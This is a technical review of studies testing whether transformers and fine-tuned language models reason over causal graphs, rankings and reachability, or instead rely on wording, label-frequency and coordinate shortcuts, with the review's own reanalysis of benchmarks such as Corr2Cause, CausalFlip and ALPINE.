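Independent work with the method has been less successful. Deshmukh and Gupta fine-tuned the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 language model on 50,000 transitivity examples, and the fine-tuned model answered Yes to every question in all five of their test sets. This shows that examples of an axiom are not always enough to teach it, though it does not refute the original results, because Deshmukh and Gupta used a different model and fewer examples.

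## Fine-tuned language models tested with changed wording, labels and graphs

A pretrained language model has more cues to use than a small network trained only on graph sentences. It has already learned associations with words and names, and fine-tuning on thousands of examples can teach it to associate particular phrases with Yes or No. Researchers check for this by changing one feature of the test problems, such as the names, without changing the correct answers. If the model works from the graph, its accuracy should not drop.

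### How Corr2Cause builds its questions

In Corr2Cause, the solver has to infer the graph from independence relations. To build the benchmark, Jin and colleagues generated all 6,325 distinct DAGs with two to six nodes and used d-separation to find which variables would be independent in each. Graphs that share the same independence relations belong to one Markov equivalence class and can't be distinguished by passive observation.

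Each problem gives the relations for one class and one claim about two variables: that one causes the other directly, that one causes the other only indirectly, or that the two have a common cause or a common effect. The correct answer is Yes if the claim holds in every graph of the class.

If A correlates with C, B correlates with C, and A is independent of B, only the graph A→C←B fits. The claim that A directly causes C is therefore correct, and the answer is Yes. If A and B also correlate, but are independent once C is known, three graphs fit: A→C→B, A←C←B and A←C→B. A causes C only in the first, so the answer is No. Most claims fail because they don't hold in every graph that fits. Of the 90 problems with three variables, only 3 have the answer Yes, and all 3 concern the graph A→C←B. In the whole dataset of 207,972 problems, 18.6% have the answer Yes.

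### Untuned models and the type of claim

Jin and colleagues first tested 17 models without fine-tuning, including GPT-4, the newest. The counts given here are calculated from their precision and recall figures. GPT-4 answered No to all 750 questions about direct causes, although the correct answer was Yes for 123 of them. It answered Yes to 649 of the 746 questions about common causes and common effects, although Yes was correct for only 158 of the 746. Its answers to these questions depended almost entirely on the type of claim.

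BART MNLI, a model previously trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, had the highest F1, at 0.33. A rule that answers Yes to every common-effect question and No to everything else would score 0.34 and find 121 of the 342 true Yes cases, the same number that BART MNLI found. A model could therefore reach the top score without reading the list of relations, though the match does not prove that BART MNLI used this rule.

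### Renaming and paraphrasing

Fine-tuning on 205,734 problems greatly raised the scores. Jin and colleagues then changed the test problems in two ways, without training the models further. Renaming turned A, B and C into Z, Y and X, and so on. Paraphrasing reworded the claim (11 tokens on average) but not the list of relations (424 tokens on average). For example, "A causes something else which causes B" became "A influences B through some mediator(s)".

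| Fine-tuned model | F1, original test | Paraphrased | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large MNLI | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| GPT2-Large | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| BERT-Base | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.35 |

After renaming, GPT2-Large scored slightly below the common-effect rule and not far above the 0.26 that comes from always answering Yes.

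Jin and colleagues chose these two changes because they had found that the phrases "a cause for" and "for D but", both from the wording for indirect causes, were more frequent in problems with the answer No. In the test set, about 8% of indirect-cause claims were correct, compared with 32% of common-effect claims. But no type of claim was correct more than half the time, so a claim's wording alone cannot produce an F1 of 0.95. The fine-tuned models must also have used the list of relations, in some way that depended on familiar letters and phrases.

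Replacing the variable names with unfamiliar letters hurt RoBERTa-Large MNLI, the best of the fine-tuned models, more on indirect causes than on direct ones. It recognised 119 of the 123 correct direct-cause claims before renaming and 86 after, while its count for the 61 correct indirect-cause claims fell from 59 to 15. After renaming, it answered Yes to only 17 indirect-cause claims, 15 of them correctly, and mostly went back to No, the usual answer to that kind of question. Over the whole renamed test, it still got 61% of the Yes cases and 97% of the No cases right, so part of what it had learned carried over.

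Neither change is a fully controlled test. The new letters reverse the alphabetical order and never occurred in the training problems, so the drop could reflect either a learned association with "D" or trouble with any unfamiliar letter. Shuffling the original six letters would have distinguished these explanations. One paraphrase also changes the meaning. "B is a cause for A, but not a direct one" rules out a direct arrow, but "B influences A through some mediator(s)" does not, so a solver that took the second sentence literally could lose marks when B affects A both directly and through a mediator.

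### Corr2Cause in 2025 and 2026

The scores above come from models dating from 2023 or earlier, some fine-tuned and some not, that gave only a final answer. Newer models have not done much better when asked for only a final answer. *Structured Thinking Matters* (Sun, Nogueira and Silva, 2025) reports an F1 of 0.33 for Qwen3-32B, an open model, and 0.48 when the model first had to write out a graph of the relations.

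Models that reason at length before answering do far better when the prompt describes a method. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, gave two such models the steps of the PC algorithm, a standard procedure for this problem. The algorithm starts with an edge between every pair of variables, removes the edge between any pair that is independent under some condition, identifies the colliders, and orients as many of the remaining edges as it can. With all the steps in one prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.66 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.65. With a separate prompt for each stage, they scored 0.84 and 0.80. Both recovered the undirected edges almost perfectly, and most of o3-mini's errors arose at the last stage, when it judged the claim against the finished graph.

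These models were not fine-tuned on Corr2Cause, so they had no opportunity to learn its particular phrases. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) also led models through the PC algorithm and found that the results held under renaming and paraphrasing. This is stronger evidence that a model can carry out a procedure it has been given than that it would have found the procedure itself.

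Not all fine-tuned models are this sensitive to wording. In *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026), Chen, Chen and Lu trained a 14-billion-parameter model to calculate causal effects from stated graphs and probabilities. The model wrote out its reasoning, and training rewarded it mainly for the final answer. With the two best training methods, it averaged about 93% on the standard test and 85.7% after another model had reworded every problem. This drop of about 7 points is far smaller than those on Corr2Cause, although the tasks and scoring differ. Current frontier models also do well on other causal tasks. GPT-6, for example, had a pass rate of 96.1% in one comparison on *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark for data-analysis agents.

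Roy and Parbhoo (2026) are more pessimistic about fine-tuning. In *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, they argue that it cannot reliably separate graphs whose descriptions are nearly the same. Their theorem assumes that training barely changes the network's internal representations. They raised the F1 of the open model GLM-5.1 from 0.34 to 0.93 by moving the choice of graph to a separate program. The model generates candidate graphs and answers simple questions about what would change under an intervention, and the program uses the answers to update the probability of each candidate.

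An extended version of Corr2Cause uses graphs of 7 to 24 variables. The accuracy of a fine-tuned RoBERTa fell from 70% on the smallest of these graphs to 35% on the largest. But every correct answer in the extended test is No, so the test cannot show whether a system can tell correct claims from incorrect ones. A model that always answered No would score 100%, higher than any system tested. RoBERTa's falling accuracy does mean that it wrongly answered Yes more often as the graphs grew.

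### Nearly constant answers and a proposed repair

The share of Yes answers matters just as much in Deshmukh and Gupta's study of the small Gemma 3 model. The version they fine-tuned on transitivity answered Yes to every question, and the one they fine-tuned on d-separation answered No to 94% of 50,000 questions. They report a 100% rate of collapse, which they define as giving the same answer more than 95% of the time. That rate is based on only these two models, and the d-separation model falls just short of the definition when all its answers are counted together. Vashishtha and colleagues fine-tuned a larger Llama model on these axioms without it collapsing.

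Deshmukh and Gupta propose a repair, an additional "semantic loss" that compares the model's answer with the graph. They credit it with producing "structural understanding". The total loss is

L_total = L_CE + λ · L_semantic.

L_CE is cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is −log of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. For transitivity, L_semantic is −log c, where c is the probability of Yes if a path exists and the probability of No if none does. But the correct label is Yes exactly when a path exists. The two losses are therefore the same quantity, apart from a tiny constant that prevents a logarithm of zero, and

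L_total = (1 + λ) · L_CE.

As λ rises from 0.05 to 0.30 during training, the loss grows by 5% to 30%. This gives the model no information about the graph beyond what the label already provides. The optimiser, AdamW, also adjusts its steps for the recent size of the gradients, which largely cancels the effect of scaling the loss.

As defined, the added loss has the wrong sign for d-separation. The model is asked whether two nodes are d-separated, but the loss rewards Yes when they are not. If p is the probability of the correct answer, training minimises −log p − λ log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 1/(1 + λ). This optimum falls from 95% at the start of training to 77% at the end. The added term would make a perfect model less confident without changing its answers.

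The repaired models did stop giving constant answers, perhaps by chance or because the code departs from the formulas. An earlier version with λ fixed at 0.05 still collapsed to constant answers, but one with λ fixed at 0.1 did not.

### Balanced accuracy on the repaired models

Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on Yes cases and the accuracy on No cases, shows whether the repair taught the model to follow paths. On the branched graphs, the correct answer is Yes in 196 of the 10,000 cases. The repaired transitivity model answered Yes 17 times and was right once. Its accuracy is 1/196, or 0.5%, on Yes cases and 9,788/9,804, or 99.8%, on No cases. The balanced accuracy is therefore 50.2%, close to the 50% that a model would get by always giving the same answer. Deshmukh and Gupta report the same answers as 97.9% accuracy and call the result a breakthrough in learning complex graph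 structures, but always answering No would have scored 98.0%.

The same calculation for every test, in per cent:

| Test | Share of Yes answers | Best constant answer | Untuned, accuracy | Repaired, accuracy | Untuned, balanced | Repaired, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer chains | 100 | 100 | 57.2 | 64.6 | – | – |
| Branched graphs | 2.0 | 98.0 | 97.9 | 97.9 | 49.9 | 50.2 |
| Reversed edges | 2.3 | 97.7 | 60.2 | 56.9 | 48.1 | 48.3 |
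| Shuffled sentences | 0.2 | 99.9 | 70.7 | 69.7 | 62.0 | 64.9 |
| Longer names | 34.4 | 65.6 | 64.6 | 62.8 | 57.6 | 60.7 |
| Adversarial | 70.8 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 69.8 | 60.6 | 60.4 |

A constant answer scores higher than the repaired model on each of the six tests. The headline gain of 42.7 points is the difference between the repaired model's average over the first five tests, 70.4%, and the 27.7% averaged by the model that always answered Yes. A model that always answered No would have averaged 72.3% on the same five tests.

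Balanced accuracy rose by about three points on the longer names, where the test is large enough to show a real difference. The gain on shuffled sentences was similar, but it came from one more correct answer among only 15 Yes cases. The repaired model got more than a third of the longer chains wrong, where every answer is Yes and the first-appearance rule is always right.

Deshmukh and Gupta designed the adversarial test to separate structural understanding from heuristics. They describe the untuned model as using heuristics and the repaired transitivity and d-separation models as understanding structure. The untuned model has a balanced accuracy of 60.6%, and the two repaired models each have 60.4%.

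A model could also have answered almost every question in this test correctly by using a shortcut, checking whether the two nodes are connected while ignoring the direction of the arrows. About 40% of the questions ask about the two ends of a long unbroken chain, and the answer is always Yes. Another 30% ask about nodes in separate chains, and the answer is always No. The rest add irrelevant chains and ask about two nodes in the main one. Only 292 of the 1,000 questions have the answer No, so nearly all of this last group must have the answer Yes.

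In each of the five standard tests, the number of Yes answers is exactly the same for the d-separation models as for the transitivity models: 10,000, 196, 226, 15 and 3,436. Two different tasks are very unlikely to produce five identical counts, so Deshmukh and Gupta almost certainly scored both kinds of model on the same path questions. If so, the 68.6% reported for d-separation does not measure performance on that task.

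### Paired questions with opposite answers

Renaming and paraphrasing preserve the answer, whereas *CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) keeps the events and much of the wording but changes the question so that the answer flips. In one pair, the first question is whether an increase in umbrella sales will cause traffic jams during the monsoon season (No), and the second is whether the monsoon will cause an increase in both umbrella sales and traffic jams (Yes).

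The benchmark has three sets of event triples, one each for confounders (common causes), chains and colliders. If every triple in a set had the same structure, a model could answer from the form of the question alone. Half the triples therefore have a different structure that reverses both answers. In one such triple, typing practice improves typing speed and a city's budget week affects neither. Wang and colleagues also balance two styles of phrasing.

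One question from each pair goes into the training data and the other into the test. A model that merely learned to associate a triple of events with an answer would get the test question wrong. Wang and colleagues trained a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters in three ways:

- on answers only
- on a written line of reasoning followed by the answer
- on the same text, while gradually removing the reasoning from the training loss, starting with its earliest tokens

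They then repeated the last two with an irrelevant passage placed before the reasoning in every training example. Accuracy in per cent, on 1,000 questions per set:

| Training | Confounder | Chain | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9 | 61.2 | 62.9 |
| Answers only | 52.4 | 63.9 | 65.5 |
| Written reasoning | 89.2 | 69.0 | 85.6 |
| Reasoning gradually removed | 90.0 | 75.7 | 84.9 |
| Written reasoning, with irrelevant passage | 69.9 | 54.7 | 71.0 |
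| Reasoning gradually removed, with irrelevant passage | 76.9 | 69.2 | 76.8 |

Training on answers alone seems to have changed the model very little, since its scores are within three points of the untuned model's. Wang and colleagues attribute these low scores to matching on meaning, but copying the answer from the paired training question would have pushed accuracy towards zero.

Training on written reasoning clearly helped, but not necessarily because the model learned to work out causal structure. The questions list no edges, but the reasoning in the training examples states the relevant structure for each triple, for example that no directed path leads from the first event to the second. Each test question concerns a triple from training, so a model could remember the stated structure and combine it with the form of the new question. That is a real ability that goes beyond matching words,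 but it relies on a graph already stored in the model's weights. The test does not show how the model would handle events it had never trained on.

The irrelevant passage lowered scores by an average of 16 points for the model trained on written reasoning and 9 points for the model whose reasoning was gradually removed. Wang and colleagues conclude that the first model relies more on spurious associations, but the passage is identical in every example, so it cannot be associated with either answer. The drop shows that extra text disrupts the model, which is a different weakness. The comparison also favours gradual removal, because that method discards the earliest tokens first and the irrelevant passage comes at the beginning.

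### What each change isolates

These studies vary the names, the wording, the share of Yes answers or the graph, and testing each change can reveal a different kind of shortcut.

| What changes | What a drop in accuracy suggests | What a model can still use if accuracy holds |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Dependence on particular names, or trouble with unfamiliar ones | Phrases, sentence order, edge counts |
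| Wording | Dependence on particular phrases | Names, edge counts, the type of claim |
| Share of Yes answers | Dependence on the more common answer | Any cue that varies between questions, such as a node's degree |
| An edge, so that the answer flips | Failure to use that edge correctly | Counts or degrees that changed along with the edge |

A model that always answers No is equally accurate when the names or the wording change. Stable accuracy under those changes is therefore informative only if balanced accuracy was well above 50% before them. Changing the share of questions whose correct answer is Yes reveals a model that always gives the same answer. It doesn't reveal one that uses the degree rule, because that rule's answers vary with the question and can be accurate on a balanced test.

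Of the four changes, changing an edge most directly tests whether a model uses the edges. If two problems differ only in one edge and have opposite answers, a model that ignores the edges gives both the same answer and gets exactly one right. CausalFlip reverses answers by changing the question, and Deshmukh and Gupta's test includes reversed graphs but does not score them in pairs with the originals. Vompa and Tammet's edited logic puzzles come closest to such a paired test, although they served as training data. Even in a paired test, a model can still use the degree rule unless each node has the same number of edges in both graphs.

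## Relations learned one pair at a time

The models trained on CausalFlip may have memorized the causal structure of each triple, which makes that benchmark a weak test of reasoning about new graphs. But a network that has stored a graph still has to infer the answer for any two nodes that did not appear together in training. Researchers test this by training a network on facts about individual pairs from one fixed order or graph, then testing it on other pairs.

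### Seven ranked items

In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues use transitive inference, a task from psychology. A person or animal learns that A ranks above B, B above C and so on, and then has to compare items that never appeared together, such as B and D. The researchers ranked seven images of handwritten characters, A to G. Their network, which has two attention layers and no MLPs, receives two images and outputs +1 if the first ranks higher and −1 if it ranks lower. Its main training covers only pairs of neighbours in the ranking.

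The neighbouring pairs do not determine the answers for distant pairs. If the relation were "beats", as in rock-paper-scissors, A could beat B and B could beat C while C beat A. A network that memorised the neighbouring pairs would also fit the training data perfectly. Geerts and colleagues point out that a network's answers for distant pairs therefore show which solution training tends to produce, not what the network is capable of.

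The study compared two versions of the task. In one, the same seven images kept their ranks throughout training, and the prompt contained only unrelated pairs with random labels, so the network had to store the order in its weights. In the other, the ranks changed with every problem. The prompt listed all neighbouring pairs with their answers, and the training question repeated one of them.

Networks that stored the order in their weights did better than chance on pairs at every distance. They were most accurate on distant pairs and on pairs that included A or G, as people and animals often are. They did no better on the neighbouring pairs they had trained on than on other pairs, which is hard to explain if they had only memorised the training pairs.

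Networks that received the order in the prompt answered questions about neighbours well. On other pairs, they did better than chance only if the pair included A or G. These pairs do not require transitivity, because A is the higher item in every comparison that includes it and G is the lower. A network can use this fact without considering any items besides the two in the question, as with the degree rule on directed graphs.

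Nine of the 15 non-neighbouring pairs include A or G. A network that got these nine right and guessed on the other six would average 80% on pairs it was not trained on, without any transitive inference. Only the other six pairs (B–D, B–E, B–F, C–E, C–F and D–F) test for transitive inference. Adding MLPs did not help the networks on these six, and ten runs from different starting weights gave the same pattern.

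### One number per item

A network can answer every question about a ranking by giving each item a number. Suppose its output for items i and j is rᵢ − rⱼ, where rᵢ is the number for item i. Training requires an output of 1 for each neighbouring pair, and the numbers 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 for A to G achieve this. The output is then 2 for B and D, and 6 for A and G. The network doesn't have to learn transitivity separately, because "greater than" is transitive for numbers.

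This also explains why distant pairs are easier. If each number is off by up to 0.6, two neighbours can end up in the wrong order, but A and G cannot.

Geerts and colleagues argue that training favours this solution because training tends towards small weights, and one consistent ranking needs smaller weights than a separate memory for every pair. They also found that the network's final vectors for all pairs of items were ordered by the items' distance in the ranking, from G–A to A–G, along the direction in which the vectors varied most. This direction accounted for about 41% of the variation. Networks that received the order in the prompt had no such arrangement.

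The network's design probably helped. Each question is a single vector containing the features of the two images side by side. The attention layers add to this vector, and the output is a weighted sum of the result. Part of the output is therefore a score for the first image plus a score for the second, which is close to a difference of two ranks before training starts. A network that received the images as separate tokens might be less likely to learn this solution.

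Geerts and colleagues found two ways to get a network to make transitive inferences when the prompt gives the order. One was to train the network first on linear regression, where each prompt lists inputs and outputs of a new linear function and the network predicts another output. With no further training, the network then inferred the order of distant pairs and was again most accurate on the most distant ones. Fitting a linear function to the labelled pairs amounts to giving each item a number, so this training had taught the network a method that also works for rankings.

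The other way was to include distant pairs among the training questions. The network took longer to learn these than neighbouring pairs, and it did not do better as the distance grew. The prompt still listed only neighbours and the ranks were new each time, so the network had to combine facts from the prompt to answer. Its earlier failure was therefore not due to a lack of capacity.

### Matching and copying

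The networks trained only on neighbours could use a simpler method, finding the question's pair in the prompt and copying its answer. Geerts and colleagues found the attention pattern this requires, known as an induction circuit. First-layer heads attended to the preceding token, which links each answer to its pair. Second-layer heads then attended from the question to the answer of the matching pair.

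The researchers measured each second-layer head's "induction strength", its attention to the correct answer in the prompt minus its average attention to incorrect ones. Induction strength rose sharply just as the network's loss dropped.

To check that these heads mattered, the researchers removed heads by setting their output to zero. Removing any one of the eight second-layer heads had little effect, except for one head with low induction strength. When they kept only that head and one other, the network's accuracy depended closely on the other head's induction strength.

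This is good evidence that copying produces the right answers for neighbours, and that several heads can do the same job. Copying also explains the guessing, since the prompt contains no answer to copy for B and D. Geerts and colleagues suggest that the exceptional head passes on information the others need, but the removals alone do not establish that. The network trained on linear regression had no induction circuit, and its attention was spread over many positions.

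### Rankings in language models

Geerts and colleagues looked for a similar contrast in language models, including versions of Gemini, Gemma and GPT-5. Each prompt gave comparisons from a ranking of 20 items and asked about two of the items. The models had to answer Yes or No without reasoning first. Some rankings matched the real-world order (whale, dolphin, goldfish), while others reversed or shuffled it.

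The models did better when the ranking matched reality. The researchers take this as evidence that knowledge in the weights supports transitive inference better than information in the prompt. But if the weights already store the fact that whales are bigger than goldfish, the model can answer without using the prompt or inferring anything.

They also added hints. Models were more accurate when told to imagine the items on a number line than on a circle, except for the smallest model, a Gemma with 1 billion parameters. The gap was widest for rankings that contradicted reality. This fits the idea that a line helps a model order the items. However, arranging items on a circle "from smallest to largest" is an odd instruction, and it may have caused some of the gap by confusing the models.

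### Graphs that are not rankings

A ranking puts every pair of items in order, but most graphs do not. In a graph made of two separate chains, A→B→C and D→E→F, nodes A and D are incomparable, meaning that no path joins them in either direction. One number per node cannot represent this relation.

Suppose a network gives each node a number and answers Yes when the target's number is higher than the source's, and No otherwise. It can answer No in both directions for A and D only if their numbers are equal. The same is true of A and E. D and E then have the same number, so the network wrongly answers No when asked whether D leads to E.

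A network with one number per node can still answer many questions correctly. If the numbers rise along every arrow, the network is right about every pair of nodes joined by a path, whichever way the question is asked. It is wrong only about incomparable nodes, which have no path in either direction, because it wrongly answers Yes for one of the two directions.

*Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (Roy and Saparov, 2025) tested how well networks learn such graphs by training four-layer transformers on one fixed graph at a time. Given two node names, a network should output Yes if a directed path leads from the first to the second. Unlike the networks that ranked seven images, these also trained on distant pairs. For a 100-node graph, they trained on nearly all of the 9,900 ordered pairs and were tested on a small number held back from training.

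Some of the graphs were grids, and the others were sets of separate chains of equal length. Each node in a k-dimensional grid has k coordinates, and a path leads from u to v exactly when each of v's coordinates is at least as large as the matching coordinate of u. A two-dimensional grid is like a street map on which every street runs one way, either north or east.

On two-dimensional grids of 100 nodes, accuracy was nearly perfect, and wider networks learned the task better. On ten separate chains totaling 100 nodes, accuracy was only about 80%, and wider networks did no better. Performance on grids fell as the number of dimensions rose, with a large drop at five. Adding nodes helped much more than widening the network, both on higher-dimensional grids and on graphs with many chains.

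### Two coordinates for any set of chains

Roy and Saparov suggest that separate chains are hard because no simple low-dimensional coordinates give the right answers. This is true of one dimension, as shown above, but two are always enough:

| Node | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Second coordinate | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Both coordinates rise along each chain. From a node on one chain to a node on another, one coordinate rises and the other falls, so the answer is No in both directions. The same layout works for any number of chains. The first coordinate is a node's position when the chains are listed one after another, and the second is its position when the order of the chains is reversed. Under Roy and Saparov's definition, every set of separate chains is therefore a two-dimensional grid graph.

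This objection is this report's own, but it uses a standard mathematical idea called order dimension, which is the smallest number of coordinates that gives the right answer for every pair. A single chain has an order dimension of 1, and two or more separate chains have an order dimension of 2. Every directed acyclic graph has an order dimension, which can be large even when all the paths are short. For example, suppose a graph has n sources, each paired with one of n targets, and an arrow from each source to every target except its partner. No path is longer than one edge, but the graph needs n coordinates when n is at least 3. Order dimension is therefore a different kind of difficulty from the path lengths that limit networks in the theory of depth.

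Since good coordinates exist for separate chains, the difficulty must lie in learning them. Roy and Saparov's own results support this. The table gives their approximate accuracies for networks of one width:

| Chains | Nodes | Nodes per chain | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 5 | about 60% |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | about 80% |
| 10 | 200 | 20 | close to 100% |
| 5 | 100 | 20 | close to 100% |

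All four graphs have an order dimension of 2, so the number of coordinates cannot explain the differences. Chain length fits them much better. A node in a five-node chain is ordered relative to only four others, which gives the network little information about where it belongs. The ten five-node chains contain only 60 pairs joined by a path of two or more edges, and Roy and Saparov reduced that information further by holding back either 20 or 40 of these pairs for testing (their descriptions differ). They also say that the shortage of examples in short chains makes coordinates hard to learn, but they claim as well that no such coordinates exist.

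The drop on grids with more dimensions is also hard to interpret, because those grids have shorter rows. With 100 nodes, a two-dimensional grid has ten positions along each direction, while a five-dimensional one has three. The experiments cannot separate the two effects.

### Two ways for the answer to be No

Roy and Saparov distinguish reverse negatives, such as C to A when a path leads from A to C, from disconnected negatives, such as A to D. The distinction is useful because a network with one number per node gets all the reverse negatives right and half the disconnected ones wrong.

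Their reported accuracy combines both kinds with the Yes questions. The paper also describes the mixture in three inconsistent ways, which changes what a simple rule would score on separate chains:

| Description of the test | Yes | Reverse | Disconnected | Always No | One number per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | 40 | 40 | 40 | 67% | 83% |
| Appendix text | 40 | 40 | 80 | 75% | 75% |
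| Appendix pseudocode | 20 | 20 | 80 | 83% | 67% |

The accuracy of about 80% on ten chains of ten nodes could therefore come from a network that nearly always answers No or from one that has learned a single ranking. The 60% on five-node chains is lower than either rule would score. Separate figures for the two kinds of negative would show what the networks had learned. The scores close to 100% are informative even without those figures, because neither rule would score that high.

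### Learning only the paths that were shown

A network can learn to write out a path instead of answering Yes or No. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *ALPINE*, trained transformers on paths from one fixed directed graph. Each training example consists of a start, a target and the nodes of a path between them. In the test, the network is given a new start and target, and any valid path counts as correct.

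An ideal procedure needs two tables. One records which nodes each node has an arrow to, and the other records which nodes can reach each target. At every step, the procedure follows an arrow from the current node to a node that can reach the target. Wang and colleagues prove that a transformer with one layer and one head can do this if its vectors have about as many dimensions as the graph has nodes.

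To study what training finds, they simplify the network so that its attention always goes to the target. If the current node is i and the target is t, the probability that the next node is k is then proportional to

exp(M_ik + V_tk),

where M and V are tables of weights. Ideally, M would hold the arrows and V would hold reachability.

Training adjusts V_tk according to how often k was the next node on training paths to t, compared with how often the network predicted it. If k was never the next node on such a path, the first number is zero and the second is positive, so training keeps pushing V_tk down, even if k can reach t.

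Suppose the training data contain the paths A→B→C and C→D→E. Node C can reach E, but it appears on the path to E only as the start, so the network never learns to move to C on the way to E. Training lowers the weight for choosing C when the target is E, just as it would for a node with no route to E. If the network then has to find a path from B to E, and B also has an arrow to a dead end, nothing it learned favors C over the dead end.

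Experiments with ordinary transformers on graphs of 100 to 500 nodes agreed with this analysis. In the one-layer networks with the highest accuracy, nearly all the attention went to the target, and the weights separated arrows from non-arrows. The reachability weights were high only for pairs shown in training paths. Reachable pairs that were not shown had almost the same average weight as unreachable ones. In most cases, accuracy was also much lower when the network had to join segments of different training paths, even with six layers and six heads.

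Wang and colleagues also tested Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle, as a graph with 73 states. Accuracy was close to 100%, but no test question required joining segments in this way, so the result is not evidence for or against the limitation.

They conclude that current transformers "cannot identify reachability relationships through transitivity". That is too general, since the networks that stored seven ranked images did infer the order of pairs they weren't trained on. The theorem covers a network with a separate weight for every combination of target and next node. Training on one combination gives such a network no information about another unless the two share a node in the right role.

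### Geometry in the weights

Noroozizadeh and colleagues found much better results on the in-weights path-star task. On stars with about 50,000 nodes, networks trained on paths to 75% of the leaves found the first node on the paths to the remaining leaves with up to 100% accuracy. With 10,000 branches, a random guess would be right once in 10,000 tries. Networks also succeeded when the path examples trained them to predict only that first node, a prediction they fail to learn when the graph is in the prompt.

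Associative memory, as Noroozizadeh and colleagues call it, is one of two ways a network can store edges. Each node u has an arbitrary vector Φ(u), and a matrix W works as a lookup table. The score for nodes u and v is Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v), which is high only if an edge joins them. To get from a leaf to the first node of its branch, the network has to look up one edge after another.

Geometric memory stores the information in the vectors themselves. The score is Φ(u)·Φ(v), which is high when the two vectors point in similar directions. If all the nodes on a branch have similar vectors, the network can find the first node in one step by choosing the neighbour of the root whose vector is most similar to the leaf's.

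In the trained networks, the vectors for a branch's leaf and first node were more similar to each other than to those of other branches, even when the network had trained only on edges. When the researchers fixed the node vectors at arbitrary values, the networks failed to learn the path task, so the geometry is probably a cause of the networks' success and not just a by-product.

Powers of the adjacency matrix help to explain how single edges can produce structure that spans many steps. An eigenvector of a matrix is a pattern of values over the nodes that the matrix only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. Raising the matrix to the tenth power raises each eigenvalue to the tenth power, so a pattern with eigenvalue 2 outweighs one with eigenvalue 1 by 1,024 to 1, compared with 2 to 1 in the original matrix. Vectors made mostly of the leading patterns therefore reflect connections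 over many steps.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that training concentrates on such patterns in a very small model with no lookup table. They can't fully explain why larger networks do the same. A lookup table would fit the edges equally well, would require storing about as much information, and can form within two training steps on small graphs.

Because Φ(u)·Φ(v) equals Φ(v)·Φ(u), the simplest form of this geometry records which nodes belong together but not which one leads to the other. It can match a leaf to its branch, but it is closer to connectivity than to reachability. Learning the large stars also required training on every edge in both directions. On harder graphs, whose branches kept splitting, the networks did better than guessing, but the task was much harder when the test leaves lay in parts of the graph from which training had included no full paths.

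### Why one network infers and another does not

The two results are compatible because they come from different training data and different tasks. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that the networks in *ALPINE* failed because they were trained only on paths and did not memorise edges as separate facts. Two other differences could matter as much. The *ALPINE* networks were trained on edges in one direction only, and their task required knowing which nodes lead to a target, while a star graph requires only choosing the right branch. Neither paper tests these differences separately.

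Fixed node vectors explain part of the contrast. The simplified network in the *ALPINE* theorem can't develop a geometry because its vectors are fixed, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues' networks also failed when their vectors were fixed. But trainable vectors are not enough, because the ordinary transformers in *ALPINE* had them and still did badly at joining segments.

In the successful cases, a simple arrangement of the nodes matches the relation well. A ranking can be represented by one number per item, and separate branches can be represented by how close nodes are to each other. Evidence that a network can infer one kind of relation therefore does not apply to graphs in general.

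### Whether coordinates are a shortcut

A network that compares coordinates does not follow any edges when it answers, but it can still be right about every pair in the graph it has stored. Within that graph, it is not using a shortcut. The coordinates depend on the edges, since training on a different graph would have produced different coordinates. Ordinary software sometimes uses a similar method, labelling the nodes of a large fixed graph in advance and comparing labels when a query arrives.

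A network that uses too few coordinates per node has learned a shortcut. With one number per node, it answers correctly for every pair in a single chain, but on separate chains it wrongly answers Yes for some pairs of disconnected nodes. Coordinates learned for one graph are also useless for another graph where the same names are in different places.

A network that stores one number per item and compares items by subtraction does not have to learn transitivity as a rule, because it cannot represent a cycle such as rock-paper-scissors. The differences rock minus paper, paper minus scissors and scissors minus rock always add up to zero, so they cannot all have the same sign.

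Stored coordinates and stored edges also differ in how they must change when the graph changes. If the arrow B→C disappears from the chain A→B→C→D, a network that follows stored edges needs to remove only that arrow. A network with coordinates has to rearrange its nodes, because four pairs of nodes become incomparable, which one number per node cannot represent. Noroozizadeh and colleagues expect geometric memory to make single facts harder to edit for a similar reason, though they did not test this.

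## Evidence from inside trained networks

A network can answer questions about a graph using either stored coordinates or stored edges. When both methods give the same answers, researchers cannot distinguish them by testing the answers alone, but the methods produce different intermediate values. Researchers can change those values while the network is running and check whether the output changes as one method predicts.

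### Ablation, patching and probes

Ablation removes part of a network. For example, Geerts and colleagues set the outputs of attention heads to zero. If accuracy drops sharply, the network depended on that part, but the drop does not show what the part was doing.

Activation patching is more specific. The researcher runs the network on one input, saves the values a component produces (its activations), and inserts them into a run on a different input. If the second run gives the first input's answer, the component carries information that decides the answer.

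*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (Wu, Hu and Zhang, 2026) uses patching to separate where an attention head attends from the information it retrieves there. In the paper's graphs, every node has exactly one outgoing edge, and the network has to name the node a given number of steps from the start. For example, one run has reached C in a graph with the edge C→D, and another has reached A in a graph with A→B and C→E. Inserting only the first run's attention weights into the second run should make it look up C in its own graph and answer E. Inserting the head's whole output should make it answer D. The networks gave the predicted answers in 78% and 81% of cases, respectively. The first result is stronger evidence because E is not the right answer in either run.

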